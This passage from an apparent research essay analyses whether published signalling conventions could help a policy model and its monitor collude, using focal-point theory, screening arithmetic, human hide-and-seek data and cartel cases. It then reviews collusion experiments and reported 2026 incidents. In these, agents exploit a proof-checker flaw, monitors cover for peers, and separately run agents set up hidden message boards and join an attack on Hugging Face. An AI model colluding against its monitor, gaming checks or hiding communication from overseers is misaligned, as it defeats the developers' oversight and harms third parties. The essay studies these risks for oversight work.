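The compute required would be manageable. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 690 chip-hours for a complete run of their 120-billion-parameter model. At that rate, five sets of documents with three seeds each would take about 10,400 chip-hours, roughly half of what Tice and colleagues used to train one of their much smaller models from scratch. Varying the amount of text and the model family would multiply the compute needed, though using smaller models would reduce it.

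If models passed this test, a harder version could give the two players different jobs. One might arrange a shop window while the other writes the shop's catalogue, and each would have to feature one tile. Small changes of wording changed models' favourite gemstones, so a convention might work only when both players read the same question. Such a convention would be of little use to a policy and its monitor, which read different prompts.

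A rise in matching would show that text can create a focal point between models that have no reason to avoid one, but not that they would use it against their developers. If there were no rise even at a hundred million tokens, it would be hard to believe that a handful of papers could cause one, at least in models like those tested.

### Models trained before and after a publication

Comparing existing models would take fewer resources. Researchers could choose a harmless convention first published on a known date, then compare models whose training data ends before that date with models whose data ends after it. If the later models match on the convention more often, reading about it might be the reason.

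A later model may use a convention for many reasons other than having read about it. Later models are usually more capable, have different post-training, and were trained on more text written by other models. The dates are also imprecise, because a convention takes time to spread after it appears and developers may add newer text in the last stages of training. A model that can search the web may find the convention during the test, so researchers would have to turn search off.

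Even closely related models can differ for reasons unrelated to a publication, as the two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census did. Comparing one model from before the publication with one from after would therefore show almost nothing about the publication's effect.

A better comparison would use many models from several developers and include similar conventions that nobody has published. If the match rate rose from 30% to 42% for the published convention and from 30% to 38% for the unpublished ones, general changes in the models would account for 8 points of the rise, leaving about 4 that publication might explain. For models with open training data, such as OLMo, researchers could also count how often the convention appears in that data.

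Someone may also write about a convention because models have already begun to use it, so the order of events can mislead. Researchers could check for this by testing models from several dates before the publication. If the match rate was already rising, the text probably described a convention that models had picked up elsewhere.

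## Does a convention that everyone can read still help colluders?

Developers can read the same papers as their models. If a signalling scheme is famous enough for two instances to expect each other to choose it, developers can expect it too and easily screen for it, which may cancel out much of its value to colluders. They would have to screen separately from the monitor, since a colluding monitor wouldn't report the signal. They could use a simple program or a weaker model that they trust.

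### How good does the screening have to be?

In the earlier example with 1,000 possible signals, two instances that had read about one well-known convention each chose it 20% of the time and matched about 4% of the time. Nearly all of those matches were on the convention (20% × 20%). Matches on the other 999 signals added only 0.06 percentage points.

Suppose developers now screen for the convention and catch it 95% of the time. Matches on the convention then get through in only 0.2% of all attempts, and the scattered matches bring the total to about 0.3%. The colluders have lost most of their advantage, but they still do better than two instances choosing at random, which would match 0.1% of the time.

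| How often screening catches the convention | Successes in 10,000 attempts | Catches in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 406 | 0 |
| 50% | 206 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 46 | 1,800 |
| 95% | 26 | 1,900 |
| 99% | 10 | 1,980 |
| Always | 6 | 2,000 |

Random choice would produce about 10 successes, so screening has to catch slightly more than 99% of uses to remove the advantage. If it catches every use, instances that know the convention succeed less often than if they chose at random, because each wastes a fifth of its choices on a signal that never works.

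These figures favour the colluders by treating a catch as no worse than a failed attempt. At 95% screening, developers catch the policy about 72 times for every success. If each catch sets the colluders back by even 1% of the gain from a success, they would do better to ignore the convention and choose among the 1,000 signals at random. The colluders can use a weakly screened convention only if developers don't react much to what the screening finds.

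The table also leaves out false alarms, which occur when honest text contains the same feature by accident. Suppose developers screen for fifty published schemes and each check wrongly flags 1% of honest texts. If the errors are independent, about 39% of honest texts will set off at least one alarm. Developers would then have to review many harmless texts or make the checks less sensitive.

Two further assumptions are that developers screen for only one convention and that the instances choose as if nobody were screening. In the earlier example, copies of one model that shared a quirk matched 36% of the time, or about 20% if the convention drew some of their choices away from the quirk. Screening for the convention would reduce that 20% to about 16%, less than half the rate for copies that had never read about the convention.

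### What people do when someone is searching

Colluders who expect screening have a reason to avoid the famous signal, but each then has to guess where the other will go instead. Hide-and-seek experiments show how people choose when somebody is looking for them. In one by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997), in *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games*, one player hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A. The other player could open one box. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, give the results:

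| Player | A (left end) | B | A (middle) | A (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| 62 seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

B stands out because of its letter, and the end boxes because of their position. The middle A is the least noticeable box, so it seems a good place to hide, but the seekers thought of it too and looked there even more often than the hiders used it. At these rates a seeker would find the prize 32% of the time. A hider who chose at random could have kept this to 25%.

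Changing the labels changed which box was popular. When the boxes read A, A, B, A, both groups most often chose the second box, the middle of the three As. When the boxes had the numbers 1 to 4, both groups preferred 3. The pattern also held when the hidden object was a mine, which the hider wanted the other player to find. Being the least noticeable also makes an option unique, and people on both sides can work out which one it is.

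Crawford and Iriberri explain the results with a level-k model. Every player starts by imagining someone who is drawn to the noticeable boxes, B and the two ends. A level-1 hider avoids that imaginary seeker by using the middle A. A level-2 seeker expects this and opens the middle A, so a level-3 hider avoids it. The table shows the hiders' choices in the researchers' preferred version of the model, with the researchers' estimates of how common each level is.

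| Level | Where the hider puts the prize | Estimated share of players | Chance of matching a level-1 hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle A | 19% | 100% |
| 2 | B or the middle A, equally often | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | Any box except the middle A | 24% | 0% |
| 4 | Either end, equally often | 25% | 0% |

When someone is searching for the hiders, each extra step of reasoning can change the answer, whereas without a searcher it usually leads to the same obvious one. Two hiders who would both have chosen B in a matching game may therefore choose different boxes just because one thought further ahead.

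Pooled results from six versions of the game, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers, suggest that people have few shared focal points left when someone is searching for them. At the rates Crawford and Iriberri report, two hiders picked at random would have chosen the same box about 27% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. A seeker would have found a hider about 28% of the time. The people in Nottingham who were trying to match, with nobody searching, did so at about twice the chance rate. The hiders weren't trying to match each other, though, and people who were trying to match while avoiding a searcher might do better.

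Researchers dispute the level-k explanation. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, ran four experiments to measure which options people notice, and the model didn't explain their behaviour with any of the four measures. Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, responds to other critics, who doubted that the model would carry over to different games. The choices do show hiders and seekers converging on the same box, and this is not in dispute.

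The 1,000 signals can show what this means for colluders. Suppose there is a second published convention that developers don't screen for.

- If both instances switch to it and each chooses it 20% of the time, they match about 4% of the time, as they did before the screening began.
- If only one of them switches, they match about 0.1% of the time, no better than chance.
- If each divides its 20% equally between the two conventions, about 1.1% of attempts succeed.

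Even a half-hearted switch is better than staying with the screened convention, as long as both instances think of the same alternative. They might, since most models in Parikh's census that avoided ketchup chose mustard. But developers can ask many copies of the model for its second choice and screen for that too, although a model disposed to collude might answer differently if it suspects a test. Developers can also check automatically for every published scheme, whereas a seeker could open only one box, but checking for more schemes produces more false alarms.

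### Public numbers that helped firms raise prices

Colluding firms have to match one another's prices, which customers and regulators can see. Some have done this using information that everyone could read.

In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. The firms' list prices were already public, but customers negotiated secret discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. The authority hoped that buyers would use the figures to shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, found instead that the average price at the 18 sampled plants rose 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose 1.9%.

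The clearest change was around Aarhus, where four plants supplied nearly all the local market. The authority published its first figures on 8 April and its next on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at the four plants rose by 20–25%. Earlier in the year they had differed by up to 30% from the local average, but by the end of the period they were all within about 2–4% of it.

Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in building work could explain the increase. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was over 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement got cheaper. But the researchers had no data from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority did not publish prices, so they could not rule out every other cause.

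The published figures probably helped by letting each firm see whether its rivals were still giving secret discounts. A firm that keeps its price high loses customers if a rival quietly undercuts it, so it needs a way to check. The concrete industry's trade association could not easily have provided one, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to misreport its prices. A reliable public source solved that problem. Such a check is different from a number for firms to settle on, and closer to the common knowledge that public ceremonies create. A paper about a signalling scheme can't show either instance what the other will do.

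A price ceiling gives sellers a number to coordinate on. Many American states limited the interest that banks could charge on credit cards. A bank might charge the maximum because it would charge more if it could, in which case the ceiling is binding. But if competition would have kept the rate lower, the ceiling is nonbinding, and a bank that charges the maximum may be using it as a focal point. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, built a statistical model to separate these cases and concluded that tacit collusion at nonbinding ceilings was common in the early 1980s. By the end of the decade the market had become more national, which made collusion harder to sustain.

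The 2001 working paper, also called *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, reports that well over half of the card issuers in its sample charged exactly the maximum. Collusion was more likely where a few banks dominated the market and less likely where the ceiling was high. A public number therefore seems to have been more useful to colluders when few firms had to agree and the number was not too far from what they would have charged anyway.

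*Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly* (Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan, 2024) also found signs of weak competition, using quarterly bank data from 1975 to 1982. When interest rates fell unexpectedly, the lowest credit-card rates on offer didn't fall, but rates on comparable personal loans with the same legal ceilings did. The researchers still call the evidence of tacit collusion on card rates only "suggestive". Groups of banks also owned the card networks, so they may have had ways to coordinate other than the ceiling.

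*The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices* had a better comparison group: five fresh fruits and vegetables that a government had exempted when it limited the markups on all others. Using this comparison, the study found that wholesale and retail prices fell after the government repealed the limits. Removing a limit on markups should not normally make goods cheaper, so wholesalers may have been using the limit as a focal point.

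Laboratory markets have not shown this effect. *Price ceilings as focal points* (2009) tested whether a ceiling helps sellers collude and rejected the idea. *Collusion through price ceilings* repeated the test in a market designed to make the effect as likely as possible, and found collusion just as unlikely with a ceiling as without one. Perhaps a public number helps only firms that are already close to colluding for other reasons. The same may be true of AI instances, since a published scheme gives them a signal to agree on but no reason to use it.

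### A convention that ended when newspapers described it

Dealers on Nasdaq, an American stock market, used to quote prices in eighths of a dollar. They generally earn more when the spread, the gap between their best buying and selling prices for a share, is wider. If every dealer in a stock avoids odd eighths, such as 1/8 and 3/8, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes*, found that odd eighths were almost absent for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, including Apple. Trading volume and the other usual explanations could not account for this, which raised the question of whether dealers were colluding implicitly.

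National newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often on 27 May, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. They also found from individual dealers' quotes that virtually all the Microsoft dealers changed together, as did virtually all the Apple dealers.

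Benston (2020), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads*, disputes that the dealers colluded. Benston objects that Christie and Schultz inferred collusion because they couldn't find another explanation, and hadn't looked at actual spreads. The sudden change after the press reports is hard to explain if some slow-moving feature of the market had kept dealers away from odd eighths. But dealers with an innocent habit might also have dropped it quickly once newspapers made it look suspicious.

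The quotes had been visible to other traders all along, so visibility alone did not end the practice. Somebody had to count the quotes, recognise the pattern and tell people about it. Screening for a published signal can fail in the same way, because developers may have read the paper that describes a scheme but never search their own models' output for it.

The press reports may also have helped the dealers to leave the convention together, because a dealer who read the news could assume that the others had read it too. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied other abrupt changes, in 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. Many of these changes were complete within a day. Dealers could therefore adopt the wide-spread convention, by dropping odd eighths, as quickly as they abandoned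 it. Exposing one convention may not prevent colluders from moving to another.

In the concrete and credit-card markets, public information helped firms raise prices or keep them high. On Nasdaq, an existing practice collapsed after publicity about it. A research paper about a signalling scheme could have either effect, because models can learn the scheme from it and developers can learn to look for the scheme. The balance depends partly on timing. A model that finished training before developers exposed a scheme may go on using it, but developers can add a check for the scheme the day they expose it. If they never add one, the paper can only help models collude.

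### Firms can try again

The market cases probably overstate how much a published convention would help AI instances, because firms meet repeatedly and can learn from failure. On 27 May 2015, Shell's petrol stations in Germany began guaranteeing some customers that they would match competitors' prices. Over the next few weeks, stations repeatedly attempted tacit collusion, usually by raising prices 3 cents around noon. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues, in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion*, argue that the guarantee and these attempts were connected. A station that raises its price and sees that nobody follows can lower it again and try another day.

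Even with repetition, firms that don't talk may reach only a limited agreement. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all know they will at least match any price rise, but lack common knowledge of who should lead or what price to aim for. Prices rise, but less than they could have with a full understanding. A partial price rise still benefits a cartel. A hidden signal offers no obvious equivalent to this partial benefit, because a monitor that misreads the signal may report the flaw.

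An instance normally starts each task with no memory of the last, so it can't learn from a failed attempt unless developers later train the model on the results. Repetition can still give the colluders more chances to succeed. If nobody screens for the convention and each attempt has a 4% chance of success, 17 independent attempts give them roughly even odds of at least one success. With 95% screening they need about 260 attempts for even odds, but developers will on average catch the policy by its fifth or sixth attempt.

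The colluders' success then depends largely on how quickly developers respond. If the instances work one after another and developers stop them all at the first catch, a pair succeeds before that catch only about 1.4% of the time. But if a company runs 10,000 pairs of instances at once and reviews the alarms a day later, it would find about 1,900 catches, and about 26 flaws would already have passed.

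## What have collusion experiments found?

The success rates in the examples so far were invented, but Callum has collected a few measured by researchers in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if some of them work against their developers. In a 2025 experiment by Järviniemi, copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully coordinated against a monitor in 31 of 3,903 attempts (0.8%). In an earlier experiment by Motwani and colleagues, copies of GPT-4 that had to settle on the same scheme agreed in 40–56% of attempts with simple schemes and 16–20% with more complex ones.

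Both results are now history. Developers have replaced these models several times, and a current model might coordinate much better or refuse more often.

Newer evidence from 2026 concerns related questions. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The executive summary gives no rate for collusion, but according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the report flags collusion between monitors and the agents they watch as a risk. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

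Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It did so to finish the user's task. This figure covers single instances doing ordinary work, so it can't be compared with the 0.8%, which is the success rate of attempts to coordinate. Anthropic has also written that agents still struggle to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals, which colluding instances might have to do.

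### What a success rate can mean

Callum points out that Järviniemi's experiment has no obvious chance baseline, so some of the 31 successes may have come from copies that would have made the same choice anyway. Callum suggests repeating the experiment without asking the models to coordinate, which would show how much of their success came from trying. The GPT-4 results need a similar comparison, since copies of one model often matched in Ballestero's harmless games even when they had no reason to.

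The results also depend heavily on task design, and Callum found that the original studies acknowledge this. Järviniemi's rate comes from 3,903 attempts at one task. If those attempts were independent, the true rate for that task is probably between about 0.6% and 1.1%, but a different task could produce a very different rate.

An average can also hide large differences between attempts. If all 31 successes came from 40 attempts of a kind that the model could recognise, its success rate would be 78% on those attempts and zero on the rest. The model could then wait for such cases and do nothing otherwise. Waiting would not help if the successes were scattered at random.

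Even a low average success rate can make at least one success likely over many attempts, as in the earlier example with screening. At a rate of 0.8%, two instances have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 87 independent attempts. But if developers notice one in ten failed attempts and stop the instances the first time they notice one, the chance that the instances succeed before being stopped is only about 7%.

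These rates also don't measure how often a model would attempt collusion. An instance that attempted it in one of every 10,000 tasks and succeeded in 0.8% of those attempts would succeed about once in 1.3 million tasks.

None of these studies varied what the models had read, so they can't show whether a published signalling scheme would have raised the rates. The experiments on market collusion didn't either, but they show in more detail what models can use as common ground instead.

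### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period the agents set their prices separately, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They also had records of up to 100 earlier periods and notes they had written for themselves. The agents could not exchange messages. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest that they cooperate or tell them that the competitor was a computer.

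The study's demand formula shows why high prices are hard to sustain. If each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and each firm earns about 22 per period. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But if one firm cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, it earns about 41 in that period, a one-time gain of about 7. If the cut starts a price war that takes both firms down to the competitive price, each earns 11 or 12 less per period than it did at 1.92 for as long as the war lasts.

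Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should focus on profit. The other mentioned that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, and combined profits came close to what a single owner of both firms would earn. When asked, the agents with the first version showed that they also knew undercutting increases sales, so a small change of emphasis in the prompt was enough to change how far the two agents cooperated.

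The researchers then looked for the agents' reasons in their plans. Of the 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the market again from there. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts over several periods, which gave each agent a reason to avoid price wars.

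Fish and colleagues call it an open question what in the models' training causes them to avoid price wars. If the models learned this from business writing, published text would have given both firms the same expectation without anyone describing a scheme for AI agents. Later training could equally be the cause. Either way, the agents could learn how the other responded from up to 299 earlier periods, while a policy and monitor that start each task without memory would have no such history to learn from.

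The researchers ran the original experiments in December 2023 and January 2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they add that the results hold for GPT-5.2 and for markets in which the firms use different pricing agents.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Conventional learning algorithms usually push prices down almost to cost in such a market, but language models sometimes did not. Agents that set one price every period, after reading the full record of both firms' recent prices, kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that instead updated a mixture of prices only every 25 or 50 periods, using summaries of past results, moved towards the competitive price level.

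The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. Bichler and colleagues think the full price record makes a high-price convention easy for agents to represent and maintain. If so, the agents can coordinate using that record, without a scheme from their training data. In some markets with two kinds of agent, one kept returning to a high price while the other charged a little less. Both stayed above cost, although they never settled on a common price.

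Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. If the word means acting against the wishes of those who deploy the instances, most of these agents also did not collude, because the firms asked for profit and got it. Under some wider definitions, the harm to customers would be enough to count as collusion. A model asked to make a profit can also fix prices more plainly. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 system cards*, a commentary on the two documents, lists price-fixing among the ways Opus 4.6 made money in a simulated vending business.

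### When the instructions forbid collusion

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to testing willingness, because in one condition the researchers told the agents not to collude. It used a market with two firms and two goods, based on an earlier experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). In each round both firms decide how much of each good to make, and each good's price falls as its total supply rises. The firms can divide the market if each concentrates on a different good. The agents saw 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept their own notes.

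The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

- *No rules.* The agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- *A written ban.* The prompt forbade collusion and market division, but nothing happened to agents that ignored it.
- *Enforcement.* An automatic system watched the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35–100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions.

Each run received a score from 0 to 4 based on how it compared with the equilibrium in which each firm responds only to its own interests. A score of 4, labelled "severe collusion", means that the firms specialised, or one firm dominated a good, much more than in that equilibrium.

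| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average score, two copies of one model | Average score, two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| A written ban | 44.4% | 2.91 | 3.13 |
| Enforcement | 5.6% | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The ban made little difference overall. The average score for copies of Grok-4 Fast fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but for GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The models may have been willing to break a rule for profit, or they may not have recognised that they were dividing the market. In the 2024 experiment, each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its competitor, so an agent could specialise without any thought of an agreement with its competitor.

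Enforcement worked much better, but mostly by punishing the agents. Agents received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and the system imposed 427 fines. In theory, enforcement deters collusion when the probability of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the extra profit. If collusion earns an extra 100 and the penalty is 400, the system has to catch it at least a quarter of the time.

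The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the system penalised firms partly for specialisation and market dominance, which the researchers also used to score the runs. Agents could therefore have lowered their scores by learning to stay under the system's limits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that fixed limits encourage this.

The scores also don't measure prices, so a market they show as divided isn't necessarily bad for customers. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents in the 2024 experiment often settled on quantities of about 80 and 5. If each firm made 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, that experiment's demand formula gives a price of 57.5 for both goods. With production costs of 40 and 50, the equilibrium price without collusion would be about 63.3, so customers would have paid less in the divided market.

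Pairs of different models divided the market at least as strongly as copies of one model. There were only three pairings of each kind, so the small difference in the table means little. In the harmless games, different models matched noticeably less often than copies. They had no such disadvantage in the market, probably because they could coordinate using their different production costs and a record of each other's choices. Two instances with that information don't need the same weights or a published scheme to divide a market.

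### Would a monitor cover for another instance?

The market agents' instructions gave them a motive to collude. A monitor would normally have to disobey its instructions to let a flaw pass, so the pricing results are weak evidence about whether monitors would let flaws pass.

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), their findings suggest that an agent that manages other agents may not assess them accurately if it thinks a poor review could get them shut down. A published signalling scheme would add little in this case, because the managing agent would only need to know that a shutdown was possible and would not need a signal from the agent under review.

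Knowing only who wrote a text seems to have less effect. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of whether models rate transcripts higher when told that Claude wrote them. Some earlier models did, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The two results are compatible, because a name on a transcript gives the reviewer no reason to think that a low rating would lead to a shutdown. But this test measures leniency towards a known author, and a model could be fair on average and still respond to a rare signal.

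### One hundred copies that disagreed

An experiment by Google DeepMind gives the clearest evidence that instances with the same weights can pursue different goals. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the company gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library of every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and included a warning that the organisers would detect it.

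In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Over the next 27 minutes the method spread through the library, and the program accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems. DeepMind sorted the agents into four groups:

- 9% exploited the flaw.
- 5% hesitated or refused at first, then joined in.
- 24% refused and objected. Some warned other agents or posted public complaints, and some stopped work in protest.
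- 62% never noticed.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 14 took part and 24 objected. If one of the 14 had needed help from another agent that knew, and had assumed that a copy of itself would be willing, it would have been wrong about 24 of the other 37, or about 65%. A policy facing those odds would be taking a large risk, since a monitor that objects might report it. An instance can use its own habits to predict which signal a copy would choose, but its own willingness may be a poor guide to whether the copy would act on the signal.

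The agents had the same weights but different contexts. Each had its own mathematical persona, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, and each had seen different things before it made its choice. The agents that changed their minds had watched others cheat without punishment, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof.

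This fits the earlier distinction between misbehaviour that depends on the prompt, as in this experiment, and a lasting goal that training has put into the weights, which every copy would have. The experiment doesn't show that copies would disagree about such a goal.

It is also only a loose example of collusion. The agents that cheated broke the organisers' rules and learned from each other, but they were competing for the same problems. They could also talk to each other, so they didn't need a focal point.

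The library, however, acted as a kind of publication within the swarm. Agents that went there to study good proofs found the method, and some copied it while others reported it. A signalling scheme would probably spread less easily, because an agent could exploit the flaw on its own, but a signal only works if another instance responds to it.

The percentages may understate how many agents were willing to cheat. If the 62 that never noticed had found out and cheated at the same rate as the other 38, about 37 of the 100 would have cheated. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but describes the paper as a case study rather than a benchmark, so the exact proportions shouldn't carry much weight.

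Objections also had little effect. The agents filed complaints through a feedback channel they believed led to the organisers, but nobody was checking it during the run. A monitor that refuses to collude protects the developers only if somebody reads its reports in time.

Disagreement between copies may not last either. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising from context might correlate dangerously across instances. The swarm suggests one way this could happen, since the agents that changed their minds were reacting to conduct that any other agent could have seen. A monitor reads its policy's output, so anything in that output that helped turn the policy against its instructions might have the same effect on the monitor.

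## How did the agents in the 2026 incidents find one another?

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI ran separately found places where they could leave messages for each other, though nobody had told them to cooperate. In one incident they met in a store of software packages inside OpenAI, and in the other on a nearly abandoned German wiki. After making contact they wrote to each other openly, so their later teamwork is weak evidence about instances that can't communicate. Their first contact is closer to the problem colluders face, because the agents had to end up in the same place without having arranged it.

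### A package store that every agent used

OpenAI says that it had not enabled communication between agents in many of its training environments, but that agents began writing files into the package store for others to read. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, one agent found on 8 May that it could leave files in the store. A few days later, another agent got stuck because someone had accidentally left a key file out of its task, and it wrote a note asking whether any other agent had the file. More agents found the notes while looking through the store's file listings, and started to read and write there too.

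OpenAI cleared this message board in early July and resumed training. Two days later the agents had built another by a completely different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). If OpenAI had removed every old message, those messages can't have led to the new board. The agents may have found one another again from scratch, or their training may have taught them to look for other agents.

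The fullest account of the July board is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with records of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents were often unreliable.

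On 8 July OpenAI started a test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same store, which let each agent see what others were installing. The agents that noticed this had usually been given an impossible task by accident. One of them started the main board with a request for help. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours and sent more than a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

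These agents hardly needed a focal point, because their work had already brought them all to the same store. They learned from the traces they saw there that other agents were present.

The number of agents also made it easier for them to find one another. If each agent has a 1% chance of leaving a note where others might look, the chance that at least one does so is over 99.99% with 1,000 agents, but only about 2% with two. The other agents then only have to find the note. Most of the agents in the July test never joined the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part. That was enough to form a large group, but it would be a poor success rate for a particular pair trying to meet.

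Agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one, but they used the earlier board far less.

### Working rules after contact

Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents on the main board developed rules for sharing tools and keeping out of each other's way, using words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. The rules didn't always work, and some groups of agents came into conflict. Because the words are ordinary English, a new arrival could guess roughly what they meant. It could also ask if it was unsure, which two instances relying on a hidden signal could not do.

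The agents did not all arrive at this organisation separately. One agent joined about ten hours after the board began and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total during the periods when that agent was active. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. A busy coordinator can spread its vocabulary to other agents by using it, whether or not they would have chosen the same words themselves.

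The agents' training may also have prepared them for this. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports an explanation from OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. A model trained this way might expect partners and know how to divide work among them, even in a test where OpenAI meant it to work alone. If so, the agents' common ground came partly from training together rather than from published text.

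### A wiki with about 20 edits in ten years

Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers made the second incident public on 4 September, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions about public statistics. An agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but several agents often received the same series at about the same time. One that had reached the fourth question could write down the questions so far and its answers, which helped another that was still on the second. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a blog post about the report by the company noze, quotes a message asking any agent "ahead on the same sequence"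 to add the later questions. The agent that wrote it evidently expected that others might have the same task. In the harmless coordination games, researchers told the models that they had a partner, but these agents worked out for themselves that there were others or learned it from earlier messages.

Most of the posts were on DSEWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Published counts of the posts differ, mainly because they cover different things:

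- *About 18,000* is the researchers' total for several public wikis.
- *Roughly 17,000* is noze's figure for DSEWiki alone. Reuters gives more than 15,000 edits there, which is compatible with it.
- *14,666* is the number of edits in the dataset that the researchers released, according to TechSpot.

noze reports that DSEWiki kept only edits of more than 64 characters, and another wiki only those of more than 100, which may be why the dataset is smaller. But *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes the released record as complete, so the missing short edits may not account for the whole difference.

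Agents made their first known test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and reached DSEWiki on 24 May. At first they mostly posted lists of links, which a moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. The edits stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

### What the agents copied once they arrived

De Marzo and colleagues used the released record to study three choices agents made on the wiki: which page to write on, what to call themselves and how to word their messages. The wiki had no index. An agent could see the page it was editing and a list of the latest edits across the site, so the researchers could reconstruct what the agent could see before each edit. They focused on 1,201 usernames under which agents had written on at least one page about the timed questions.

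Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to how visible they were. If a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, an agent adding to an existing page chose it about a fifth of the time. The number of agents a page had already attracted mattered much less. Among pages that had attracted similar numbers of agents, one with ten recent edits was eight times as likely to gain a newcomer as one with a single recent edit. But pages with about fifty earlier authors were no more likely to gain a newcomer than pages with a few, when their numbers of recent edits were similar.

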